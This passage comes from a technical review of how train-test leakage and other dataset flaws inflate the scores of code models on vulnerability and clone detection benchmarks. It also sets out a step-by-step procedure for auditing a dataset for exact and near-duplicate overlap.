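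Zhou and colleagues tested how leakage affects scores only on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems for code generation. StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, which they report as a 4.9-fold advantage. That ratio is based on very few solved problems. They found 108 leaked problems in all of APPS, so if half of these are in the test set, 4.4% is two or three problems. Leaked problems may also be easier, since many are popular exercises from the practice site LeetCode.

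The leaked samples hardly change the overall score. The paper gives the leaked share of APPS as 10.8%, but 108 out of 10,000 is 1.08%. By the formula for copied samples, a leaked share of 1.08% would raise the score from 0.90% to about 0.94%.

### Dividing the test at the training cutoff

Most leading developers do not publish their pretraining data, so researchers often separate test cases that became public before a model's cutoff from those that became public afterwards. Szolnoki and Antal did this for the chronological test set of JavaVulBench, using the publication date of each CVE. To save money, they computed F1 for the larger language models on a sample of 200 methods.

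| Model | Cutoff used | Methods possibly seen | F1, all sampled methods | F1, later methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

If memorised reports had inflated the scores, F1 should be lower on the later methods, but it was higher for three of the four models. Szolnoki and Antal say that all four improved, but DeepSeek-v3 got slightly worse. They suggest that the earlier flaws are harder to detect.

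The sample is too small to rule out inflation. About 82 of the 200 methods are later than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff. If 17% of those are vulnerable, as in the whole dataset, about 14 are vulnerable. A detector that finds 8 of the 14 and raises 11 false alarms has an F1 of 0.48, and finding one more would raise it to 0.53. Every difference in the table could therefore come from one or two methods. The share of vulnerable methods may also differ between the earlier and later cases, which alone would change F1.

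Testing only on CVEs published after a model's training cutoff does not always keep the test code out of pretraining. The vulnerable function has often been in a public repository for years, so the model may have trained on the code but not on the report. The fix can also predate the report, in which case the model may have seen the repaired code or a commit message that reveals the vulnerability.

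The cutoff may also be uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code generation research, found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek's or Qwen's models in the sources it examined. Some developers give one date for pretraining and another for later training. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pretraining data end in September 2025 and the later training data in May 2026. An audit that used only the first date would treat code from the eight months in between as unseen, even though the model may have trained on it.

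Despite these problems, a score on later cases is useful on its own. If a model finds flaws whose reports and repairs both appeared after all its training ended, it can't have memorised the answers. Comparing that score with the one on earlier cases is much harder to interpret, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. It would help to test an older model whose cutoff precedes all the cases. If it also does better on the later ones, they are probably easier.

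### Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Another approach, called membership inference, tries to tell from a model's output whether a sample was in its training data. The simplest signal is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it))

Memorised text should have low perplexity, but simple, conventional code does too, whether or not it was in the corpus. When Zhou and colleagues ranked known leaked and non-leaked samples by StarCoder's perplexity, usually only 40% to 50% of the samples with the lowest perplexity were leaked. Half of all the samples were leaked, so picking samples at random would have done as well.

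*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares each sample with rewritten versions of itself instead of with other samples. A language model renames the functions and variables and replaces the test inputs, without changing what the code does. SrDetection flags the sample if the original has a lower perplexity under the tested model than every rewritten version. In one example, the original had a perplexity of 1.71 and its ten rewritten versions ranged from 2.03 to 2.76. When the tested model's token probabilities are not available, SrDetection gives that model the beginning of each version and checks whether it completes the original more faithfully than the rewritten ones.

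Li and colleagues tested the method by training two open models further on half of a set of APPS samples, then trying to identify which samples were in that half. Guessing would give an F1 of about 50%.

| Model | Passes over the samples | F1 with token probabilities | F1 from output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 70.0% | 49.6% |
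| Llama 3.1-8B | 5 | 84.1% | 78.5% |

After a single pass of extra training, the version of SrDetection that uses only output performs close to chance. The better results are probably too favourable, because Li and colleagues first removed every sample whose original wording already had the lowest perplexity. SrDetection would have flagged these samples before the extra training, so removing them excludes many potential false alarms from the test.

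False alarms seem likely in practice. In the example above, the original calls two variables `left` and `right`, and a variant calls them `left_limit` and `right_limit`. Most programmers would choose the shorter names, so a model may find them more predictable without having memorised the program. SrDetection also flags 58% of the benchmark BigCodeBench for StarCoder2-3B, although that model came out in February 2024, months before the benchmark.

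Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, use a classifier to recognise signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's samples. They fine-tune a second model, the shadow model, on some of the samples and withhold others. For each sample, they record how closely the shadow model's answers match the reference solution, whether the answers pass the tests, and their perplexity. They train the classifier on these measurements to recognise samples that were in the fine-tuning data, then apply it to the answers of the model under investigation.

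The classifier's average MCC was between 0.63 and 0.81 when the shadow model and the investigated model were of the same kind. It dropped to between 0.41 and 0.57 when they were different, which is the realistic case for a commercial model. The classifier also identified over 65% of the 108 APPS problems known to be in StarCoder's corpus. In the main experiments, the investigated models were trained on the leaked samples ten times. Varying the number of passes between 5 and 15 made little difference, but a file in a real pretraining corpus may occur only once.

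Both studies cover code generation, so the accuracy of their methods on clone and vulnerability data is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' classifier needs a reference solution and preferably test cases, which a yes-or-no question about a function doesn't have. SrDetection could be applied to any function, but it would only suggest that the model had memorised the code. A model can memorise a QEMU function without learning about its flaw. To test whether it has also memorised the label, researchers need a question that the model could answer correctly only if it had seen the benchmark's answers, as in the file-name test.

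### Current models on newly published flaws

Few test cases are more recent than the newest models' training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for Grok 4.7, which leaves only a few months of later cases. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) lists a stated cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Recent vulnerability tests mostly use agents, which are language models that can open files and run tools, and often cover whole codebases instead of single functions. *Revelio* (2026) reports that its agent found 175 vulnerabilities in 100 codebases from the benchmark CyberGym, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 55 and OpenAI's Codex found 39. It estimates that the agent can find more than two thirds of CyberGym's memory-safety flaws. Because these flaws were already public, the paper adds ten C and C++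 flaws disclosed after the release of every model in the study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and turns off web search. This keeps the published reports out of the pretraining data, but ten cases allow only a rough estimate of recall. An agent that found eight of the ten could have a true recall between about 44% and 97%.

Other recent tests are just as small:

- *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) checked 40 CVEs against the models' stated cutoffs. Only three were later than any of them. Several agents attempted the same three, which produced 16 results per setting, and the paper declines to calculate a before-and-after rate from so few flaws.
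- *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used flaws in four plugins, disclosed in September and October 2025, but could not establish the models' exact cutoffs. It argues that leakage is unlikely because every model missed the flaw disclosed on 15 September. That is weak evidence, since missing one flaw says nothing about whether the models had information on the other three.

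Xiong and Zhang report a score on code written after the model's training cutoff, though for a related task and a model from 2025. Their agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, sorts static analysers' warnings into real flaws and false alarms. On C and C++ code dated 10 to 12 months after the cutoff, it identified 95.5% of the false alarms, with a precision of 95.5%. The same model without the agent's tools identified 36.4%. These percentages would fit 21 and 8 out of 22 false alarms, so this test is probably small too. On the much older OWASP Benchmark, the best agent left 6.3% of the harmless programs flagged, compared with over 92% before filtering. The result on the later code is about as good, so the agent evidently doesn't need memorised answers to do well at this task. The languages and kinds of flaw differ, however, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much exposure might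 have helped on OWASP.

The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate in clone detection scores. BigCloneBench, OJClone and Google Code Jam all consist of code that was public years before any current model's cutoff. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 detected semantic clones better than traditional tools. Those results are now dated, and outperforming a tool with no training data doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the test code. Solutions to programming contests held after a model's cutoff would make a cleaner test, because they could not have been in its pretraining corpus.

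## Other reasons why scores fall on stricter tests

A stricter test usually changes more than the overlap between training and test data. It may also have better labels, fewer vulnerable functions or code from other projects, and any of these can lower F1 even if the original test had no leakage. Researchers call a difference in kind between training and test data a distribution shift.

### StarCoder2 on Big-Vul and PrimeVul

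The best-known drop in vulnerability detection scores combines all of these changes. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models on Big-Vul and tested them on both Big-Vul and PrimeVul, then repeated the PrimeVul test after fine-tuning on PrimeVul. The scores are F1 in per cent.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
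| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

Always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of about 5% on PrimeVul, and of the models trained on Big-Vul, only CodeT5 scored higher. The last two columns use the same test set, so the 15-point difference between StarCoder2's scores in them comes from the training data. Even after training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 scored 50 points lower there than it did on Big-Vul, and leakage could explain part of that gap.

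Exact copies explain little of the drop in scores. If 5.8% of the Big-Vul test functions were vulnerable, as in the whole dataset, StarCoder2's F1 and its accuracy of 96.20% imply a recall of about 71% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. Of the vulnerable test functions, 12.7% had an exact copy in the training set. Even if StarCoder2 caught all of these, the copies would have raised its recall by only about 4 points. Removing near-duplicates from Big-Vul also left LineVul's MCC unchanged.

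The lower share of vulnerable functions explains more of the drop. If StarCoder2 kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would be about 56% on PrimeVul, where 2.7% of the test functions are vulnerable. That accounts for 12 of the 50 points. Training can also be harder when vulnerable functions are rare, so Ding and colleagues increased the penalty for misclassifying one by up to 40 times. UniXcoder's F1 improved slightly, but the model still missed around 90% of vulnerable functions when they limited false alarms to 0.5% of harmless functions.

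More than 30 points of the drop remain. PrimeVul also differs from Big-Vul in its projects, its labelling rules and its split by date. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show how many points each contributed.

### Wrong labels that a model can predict

Three studies checked by hand how many functions labelled vulnerable were actually vulnerable. Ding and colleagues sampled 50 functions per dataset, Croft and colleagues sampled 70, and *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* sampled 100. Ding's team took its figures for Big-Vul and DiverseVul from Chen and colleagues.

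| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 25% | 54% | 39% |
| Devign | 24% | 80% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | not checked | 65% |
| D2A | not checked | 29% | not checked |
| PrimeVul | 86% and 92% | not checked | not checked |

PrimeVul uses two rules to label functions as vulnerable, and each has its own accuracy figure. The first labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one that a security commit changed, and 86% of these labels were correct. The second labels a function vulnerable if the public description of the flaw names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Of these labels, 92% were correct.

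The estimates for Devign range from 24% to 80%, mostly because the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues counted ambiguous cases as correct, such as functions that merely called the vulnerable one, while *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* counted those as wrong. It also suggests that their figure is higher because it includes harmless functions, but Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

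When developers fix a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter to a function, they also have to change every function that calls it, and Big-Vul wrongly labels all of these callers as vulnerable. Such changes explain 48% of the wrong Big-Vul labels in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. In Devign, 54% of the wrong labels came from commits that had security-related words in their messages but fixed no flaw.

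As with BigCloneBench, a detector can learn to repeat such errors. Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on their hand-checked functions with the original and then the corrected labels. Every function was originally labelled vulnerable, so no alarm could be false and precision started at 100%. With corrected labels, it fell to 71% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 20% on D2A, slightly below the share of correct labels in each sample. LineVul was therefore at least as likely to flag a wrongly labelled function as a truly vulnerable one.

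A detector trained on Big-Vul may therefore have learned to predict which functions developers change in a security commit. That skill no longer helps under PrimeVul's labels, so F1 would fall even if both datasets had the same amount of overlap between their training and test sets.

### Patch pairs

PrimeVul's test set includes 564 patch pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each result. StarCoder2 was trained and tested on the dataset named, and the GPT-4 rows are for PrimeVul.

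| Detector | Both correct | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, Big-Vul | 35.2 | 42.0 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| StarCoder2, PrimeVul | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 5.1 | 71.6 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

When StarCoder2 flagged a vulnerable PrimeVul function, it also flagged the repaired version 78% of the time. Its predictions evidently depended mostly on text that the two versions share, which can't be the flaw.

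GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 73 pairs right and reversed 47. Random guessing reverses about as many pairs as it gets right, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, so GPT-4 had some slight ability to recognise a repair. It is therefore a little harsh of Ding and colleagues to conclude that GPT-4 did no better than guessing, on the grounds that guessing gets more pairs right. StarCoder2 got 13 right and reversed 7, which could easily be luck. Both models are now outdated.

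Unusually, StarCoder2 got 35% of the pairs right on Big-Vul and labelled only 2% the wrong way round, so something in Big-Vul helped it distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. An ability to recognise flaws should have carried over to PrimeVul, but the model trained on Big-Vul got only 0.9% of the pairs right there. A difference in layout is a plausible explanation, since trimming the spaces around each line more than halved LineVul's F1 on Big-Vul.

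### ReVeal

An earlier study, *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four detectors on real code in 2020 and introduced a fifth, ReVeal. It used Devign's FFmpeg and QEMU functions and a new collection of 18,169 functions from Chromium and Debian, 9.2% of them vulnerable. The team first tested the detectors as trained on their original data, then retrained them on each collection with 30 random splits. The scores are F1 percentages, and all except those in the first column are medians.

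| Detector | Published | Original training, Chromium and Debian | Retrained, Chromium and Debian | Retrained, FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 10.4 | 30.3 | 56.0 |
| Russell and colleagues, trained on Juliet | 84.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Devign | 73.3 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 57.2 |
| Always answering "vulnerable" | not applicable | 16.8 | 16.8 | 62 |

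The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 73% without retraining and 54% with it, relative to the published scores. It names four causes: duplicates, rare positives, irrelevant features and models too simple for the task. The data behind the published scores contained many duplicates, up to 69% after preprocessing. However, the 73% drop is not an estimate of the effect of leakage, because the first three detectors also moved from partly or wholly artificial code to real projects, and the team did not remove the duplicates and test again on the original data. *Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) links the same 73% drop to the rarity of vulnerable functions.

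One experiment shows how much the rarity of vulnerable code matters during training. Researchers balanced ReVeal's training data by removing harmless examples and adding artificial vulnerable ones, which they made by blending the vectors of real ones. ReVeal's F1 on Chromium and Debian rose from 22% to 41%. Both scores came from random splits, so the 19-point difference arose without any deliberate change in the overlap between training and test data.

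The team also removed every patch that changed more than one function, and ReVeal's F1 fell from 41% to 26%. This eliminated overlap between functions repaired in the same commit, but it also removed many wrong labels and left less training data. The team used this test only to check that its other conclusions still held.

Szolnoki and Antal credit this study with showing that a random split raises F1 by 15 to 40 points over a project-disjoint one. The 2020 version contains no such comparison, and all its retraining experiments use random splits. They cite the 2022 journal version, so the figure may come from material added later. The nearest result in the 2020 version is for the Devign detector, which scored 17% on Chromium and Debian after training on FFmpeg and QEMU, and 30% after training on Chromium and Debian. However, the two training sets behind this 13-point gap also differ in their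 labels and in their share of vulnerable functions.

### Real-Vul

Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, tried to imitate a scan of a whole project. (This Chakraborty is not the first author of the ReVeal study.) They took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in Big-Vul. For each project, they put the 80% of vulnerable functions that were repaired earliest into the training set and the rest into the test set. They then added the project's other functions from two snapshots, an earlier one for training and a later one for testing. The test set of the resulting dataset, Real-Vul, has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others.

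These are LineVul's scores in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 96 | 84 | 90 |
| Big-Vul | Real-Vul | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| Real-Vul | Real-Vul | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real-Vul, balanced | Real-Vul | 11 | 99 | 20 |
| Real-Vul, balanced by adding variants with dead code | Real-Vul | 37 | 65 | 46 |

The Real-Vul test, where LineVul's score fell from 90% to 2%, probably had more leakage than the original test. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from Big-Vul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of Big-Vul. The paper doesn't mention removing the shared functions. If they were left in, LineVul had already trained on most of the vulnerable test functions and their labels, which would explain why its recall rose.

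F1 fell because of false alarms. Only 0.12% of the test functions are vulnerable, and this rarity alone would have reduced LineVul's F1 to between about 20% and 50%. The range is wide because the share of vulnerable functions in the original test set is unclear from the paper's figures. LineVul also flagged 13% of the harmless functions (114,629), compared with less than 1% on Big-Vul. Big-Vul's harmless functions all come from files that a security fix changed, so LineVul had never trained on typical code from the rest of a project.

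After training on balanced Real-Vul data, LineVul had an F1 of only 20%. However, its recall was 99% and its precision was 11%, so it flagged only about 1% of the harmless functions. On a test set that was half vulnerable, the same detector would have an F1 of 99%. That is suspiciously good, and it is incompatible with the AUC of 51.4% that the paper also reports for this model. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random vulnerable function above a random harmless one, so 51.4% would be close to guessing. Real-Vul's scores should therefore be treated with caution.

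Chakraborty and colleagues blame the false alarms mainly on overfitting to particular tokens. To test this, they compared how often the tokens that LineVul associated with flaws appeared in its false alarms and in its correct ones, and found no statistically significant difference. Adding dead code (code that never affects a program's output) to the vulnerable training examples raised F1 from 20% to 46%, which is better evidence for their explanation.

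### Judging a function without its context

All these tests require a model to judge whether a single function is vulnerable, but the function's code may not contain enough information to tell. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* gives the example of a function that divides by its argument `num_splits`. The function is safe if every caller first checks that the number isn't zero; otherwise, an attacker may be able to crash the program.

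The paper's two raters examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 151 really were. To confirm each of the 151, they needed information from outside the function, usually what another function returned or which arguments the callers could pass. They then took 90 functions labelled harmless and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable, which they managed for 82.

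The paper argues that detectors' high scores must therefore come from irrelevant features. It supports this with its word-count classifier, which scored an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, close to the best published detector's 0.96. On DiverseVul, however, the classifier scored 37 points below the best detector.

The argument is somewhat overstated, because a function's text can make a flaw more likely without proving it. A function with an unchecked division is more likely to be flawed than one with no division, and a detector that learned this would legitimately beat chance. The test of the harmless functions was also very strict. The raters counted one of them as "vulnerable" when they passed it a null pointer, which would crash a great many C functions. Still, such hints could hardly produce an F1 of 0.96 on Big-Vul, where the raters checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 61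 were not the source of a flaw.

A model can use word counts to recognize a copied function or a project's own names, and those clues stop working once researchers remove the overlap. But word counts can also reflect a difference in how the dataset's builders collected vulnerable and harmless functions, which isn't leakage. That difference applies to every project, so it would remain in a project-disjoint split, and scores could still be misleadingly high without any overlap.

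### Comparisons that isolate leakage

To measure leakage alone, researchers need to keep the test samples fixed, which also fixes their labels and the share of positives. They then need two training sets of the same size, with the same share of positives and the same quality of labels, that differ only in whether they overlap with the test set. The effect of the overlap is

F1 after training with the overlap − F1 after training without it

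averaged over several training runs.

An experiment on shared projects, for example, could use 500 functions from FFmpeg as the test set. One training set would have 9,000 functions from other projects and 1,000 more from FFmpeg. The other would replace those 1,000 FFmpeg functions with 1,000 from an additional project, with the same share labelled vulnerable. Neither training set should contain copies of the test functions, or the result would mix the effect of copied functions with that of shared projects.

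The table lists the main designs from most to least informative. One comes from *VulEval* (2024), a benchmark that splits the same vulnerability data 80:10:10, once at random and once by commit date.

| Design | Examples | What changes besides the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same test samples, equally large training sets | Hernández López and colleagues on pretraining; Liu and colleagues' grid of programming problems | Very little, though the grid also changes whether the test functions themselves occur in training |
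| Same test samples, overlap added to or deleted from training | Evertz and colleagues; Mastropaolo and colleagues; Yadav and Wilson | Often the size of the training set |
| Same trained model, overlapping samples deleted from the test | Allamanis; Croft and colleagues | The difficulty of the test and its share of positives |
| Same dataset, different split | Loose and colleagues; Szolnoki and Antal; Chiu; *VulEval* | The test samples, and often the amount of training data |
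| Different dataset | Ding and colleagues; *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*; Chakraborty and colleagues; Lu and Lagaisse | Labels, share of positives, projects and method of collection |

None of the studies in the first row tests vulnerability detectors, so estimates of how much shared projects raise the detectors' scores depend on the weaker fourth design. Equal proportions don't solve all of that design's problems. In *VulEval*'s split by date, the training patches end in March 2018 and the test patches begin in July 2022. A lower score could reflect changes in the code over those more than four years as well as the loss of leaked information.

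Removing every kind of overlap at once makes a test fairer but doesn't show which kind affected the scores. *X-LocVul* (2026) describes a protocol that groups functions by project and commit, handles duplicates and very similar patch pairs, and trains only on commits older than the test. Researchers would have to remove these controls one at a time to measure the effect of each. Other researchers can't do this with the original split, because the files retained from the paper's detection experiments include neither the predictions nor a list of which functions were in which set.

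Strict controls also reduce the amount of data. PrimeVul has 5,480 patch pairs, but Li and colleagues were left with 1,122 functions, partly because they kept only one function per commit and their graph tool couldn't parse some functions. A detector trained on so little data might score lower even if leakage had never inflated its score, so the fair comparison is with a random split of the same 1,122 functions.

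## How a leakage audit is carried out

A leakage audit measures how much of a test set overlaps with the training set, and how far that overlap raised the score. Researchers can run one on their own data before training, or on a published dataset whose scores they want to check. It has seven steps:

1. State the use that the score should predict.
2. Record the project, commit, date, functionality and patch pair of every sample.
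3. Find exact copies.
4. Find near-copies.
5. Count the test samples that share a project, commit, functionality or period with the training set.
6. Split the data again, or delete the overlapping samples.
7. Retrain the model several times and compare the scores.

Apart from the retraining, most of the audit takes little work. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of datasets, notes that correct labels take hundreds of hours of expert work, while a split by project or date needs little more than reliable project names and timestamps. Even so, 55% of the datasets it reviewed have no reported measure against leakage. Evertz and colleagues examined papers on language models in security research and found a leakage problem in 57% of them.

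### The intended use and the list of samples

An audit starts by defining the tool's intended use, as Allamanis recommends, because that use determines which overlaps between training and test data matter. A general vulnerability detector might be intended for functions written after its release, in C projects it was not trained on. Shared projects, shared commits and training code written later than the test code are then all potential leakage.

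To count these overlaps, an auditor needs a table with one row per sample. Each row holds the sample's set (training, validation or test), label, project, commit, functionality and patch pair, plus a hash of its text. It should also hold the commit date and the CVE date, because a repair and the public report about it can be months apart. Ding and colleagues sorted PrimeVul by commit date, while Szolnoki and Antal used the CVE date. For a clone dataset, each row should describe a single fragment, and a separate list should record which fragments form pairs.

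Without such a table, an outsider can't check the split. For example, the public files of *X-LocVul* lack commit identifiers, timestamps, function hashes and pair identifiers. *X-LocVul* therefore claims only "protocol-level leakage controls", meaning it describes the rules but can't show that every function followed them.

Merged datasets often have missing entries. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) combines patch pairs from PrimeVul and two other collections. It looks up missing project names in the US National Vulnerability Database and keeps only pairs with a complete record. Removing incomplete records and duplicates left 8,065 of the original 12,190 pairs.

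### Exact copies

Comparing every test function with every training function character by character would be slow, so auditors compare hashes. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for completing code that describes computer hardware, gives a short algorithm for this:

1. Normalise the text of each training sample, for example by removing differences in line endings and spacing.
2. Compute the hash of the normalised text and store it in an index.
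3. Normalise and hash each test sample in the same way.
4. Discard the test sample if its hash is already in the index.

An auditor should compare the two labels before discarding anything, because only copies with matching labels are likely to raise the score.

The result depends on how much the normalisation removes. Ding and colleagues strip all spaces, tabs and line breaks; omitting this step left copies in DiverseVul. Ievtushenko and colleagues also strip comments. In Python, removing all white space could give two functions that behave differently the same hash, because indentation determines whether a statement belongs to a loop.

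Labels and markers that researchers add to code can also hide copies. Yadav and Wilson checked a set of bug fixes that Fu and colleagues used to train a later repair model. Each sample has markers around the faulty lines. With the markers included, 1,613 of the 1,695 distinct validation samples also occurred in the training set. Some samples differed only in where the markers were placed. When Yadav and Wilson deleted the markers, every validation sample had a copy in the training set. The decision about when to stop training was therefore based only on code the model had already seen.

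Yadav and Wilson also removed repeats within each set before comparing the sets. This makes the counts easier to interpret, because a leaked function that occurs five times in the test set counts only once.

### Near-copies

A developer who copies a block of code often changes a variable or adds a line of debugging output, so the copy's hash no longer matches the original's. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017), a study of copied code snippets, therefore searched in three steps, comparing hashes of whole blocks, then hashes of their tokens, and finally using the token matcher SourcererCC to find blocks more than 80% similar.

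Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, designed the tool to find clones of Types 1 to 3 in very large collections. It keeps an index of tokens, so it only has to compare blocks that already have some tokens in common. Allamanis adapted the method to look for duplicates in training data:

1. Split each sample into tokens and keep only the identifiers (names of variables, functions and types) and the literals (numbers and strings).
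2. Build a set, T₀, that contains each distinct token once.
3. Build a multiset, T₁, that also records how often each token occurs.
4. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two samples' sets and of their multisets.
5. Treat the samples as near-duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

For two sets A and B, the similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

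For multisets, the calculation uses token counts. A token that occurs three times in one sample and five times in the other adds 3 to the numerator and 5 to the denominator.

Suppose a developer copies a function that has 20 identifiers and renames k of them. The copy shares 20 − k names with the original, and the two functions together have 20 + k distinct names.

| Names changed | Shared names | Names in both together | Similarity of the sets | Above 0.8? |
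|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 21 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 3 | 17 | 23 | 0.74 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | No |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.00 | No |

In general, the similarity stays above 0.8 only if fewer than one name in nine has changed. A developer who adapts a function to another project's naming style can easily change more names than that and still produce an almost perfect copy.

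Renaming one or two heavily used variables can be enough to hide a copy, because the multiset similarity can fall below its threshold even when the set similarity does not. Suppose the 20 names occur 60 times in total, and the two renamed ones account for 12 of those. The multisets then share 48 occurrences out of 72, a similarity of 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.7.

An auditor can look for renamed copies by replacing each name in the code with a placeholder, numbered in order of first appearance, and hashing the result. Functions that differ only in the names they use then match. This also produces more false matches, because unrelated functions with the same structure match too. Preprocessing created duplicates in Devign in the same way.

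The method can't find clones that share only behaviour. Two functions with 20 names each must share 18 of them to pass the threshold. If one copies a file byte by byte and the other uses a library call, they might share four, for a similarity of 4/36 = 0.11. Lowering the threshold that far would match many unrelated functions that use `i`, `len` and `0`. *TRACER* (2026), a method for finding benchmark tasks in training data, compares task descriptions because correct solutions to one task may have little code in common.

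In *ReMaRL* (2026), a paper on training language models, one training task and one task in the public benchmark HumanEval both ask for a function `select_words(s, n)` that picks words by their number of consonants. The two tasks include the same sample input but have different reference solutions. The team removed the training task and set aside 156 training rows in all. The paper does not count these as 156 confirmed leaks, because some are common elementary exercises that two people could have written independently.

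*SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* (Saini, Sajnani and colleagues, 2016) reports that its search for near-copies has a precision of 86% and a recall of 86% to 100% on the first three clone types. Allamanis inspected 200 pairs flagged by his version of the search and found no false matches. But he was comparing whole files, which contain more names than single functions and are less likely to match by accident. An audit of functions should therefore include its own manual check of a sample of matches.

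An audit takes a modest amount of computation. Allamanis's tool compared 112,000 files with each other, making about 6.3 billion comparisons, in five hours on a 16-core machine. Comparing PrimeVul's test set with its training set would take about 4.8 billion comparisons. The tool comes with tokenisers for Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, so an auditor of a C dataset has to add one.

### Patch pairs, short functions and chains of copies

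This method treats the two versions of a patch pair as near-duplicates. If a repair adds one new name to a function with 20, the similarity of the sets is 20/21 = 0.95. If the repair only changes `<` to `<=`, the similarity is 1, because the method ignores operators. A filter that ignores labels would delete one version of almost every pair, removing the cases that test whether a detector can recognise a repair.

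Both versions should therefore stay in the dataset, and in the same set. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector has been trained on nearly all of the test function's text with the opposite label. *Mitigating fix reversal* avoids this in three of its four datasets by assigning whole repair commits to the training, validation or test set, and uses PrimeVul's official split for the fourth. Ievtushenko and colleagues also drop both versions if either matches a function already in the dataset, so that removing copies leaves no version without its partner.

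Very short functions can match by chance. For example, two programmers who each write a function that returns the size of a buffer may independently produce the same line. Allamanis therefore leaves out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, but applying that limit to single functions could exclude a large part of a dataset. Without a limit, the method is erratic, because changing one name in a function with nine or fewer distinct names lowers the similarity to 0.8 or less.

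A sensible compromise is to search short functions for exact copies only and to report how many there are. Some of these matches may not be leakage, because a new project will also contain trivial functions that look like those in the training set. A fair test can therefore include them.

Similarity is also not transitive, so A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. Suppose B is a copy of A with two of its 20 names changed, and C is a copy of B with two other names changed. A and B have a similarity of 0.82, and so do B and C. But A and C share only 16 of their 24 distinct names, so their similarity is 0.67.

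Allamanis's tool nevertheless puts all three in one group, which makes it faster. He found that this did not reduce its accuracy on files. Grouping is the cautious choice for splitting the data because it keeps C out of the test set when A is in training. But it can remove too much when the auditor uses it to delete duplicates. Keeping only A from the group would delete C, even though the two are fairly different, and a long chain of similar pairs can group functions that have almost nothing in common.

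### Counting the other overlaps

Once the table of samples is complete, the remaining overlaps are a matter of counting. For each test sample, the auditor checks whether the training set contains:

- a function from the same project, or from a fork or other related project
- a function from the same commit
- labelled pairs for the same functionality, in a clone dataset
- code written later than the test sample, and in particular its own repaired version

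The auditor should count vulnerable and harmless test functions separately, because only copies of vulnerable functions raise recall. It also helps to count combinations of overlap, since a test function can overlap with the training set in more than one way. If 15 of 100 vulnerable test functions have a copy in the training set, and 12 of those copies come from the same project as the test function, a project-disjoint split would remove most of the copies but not all.

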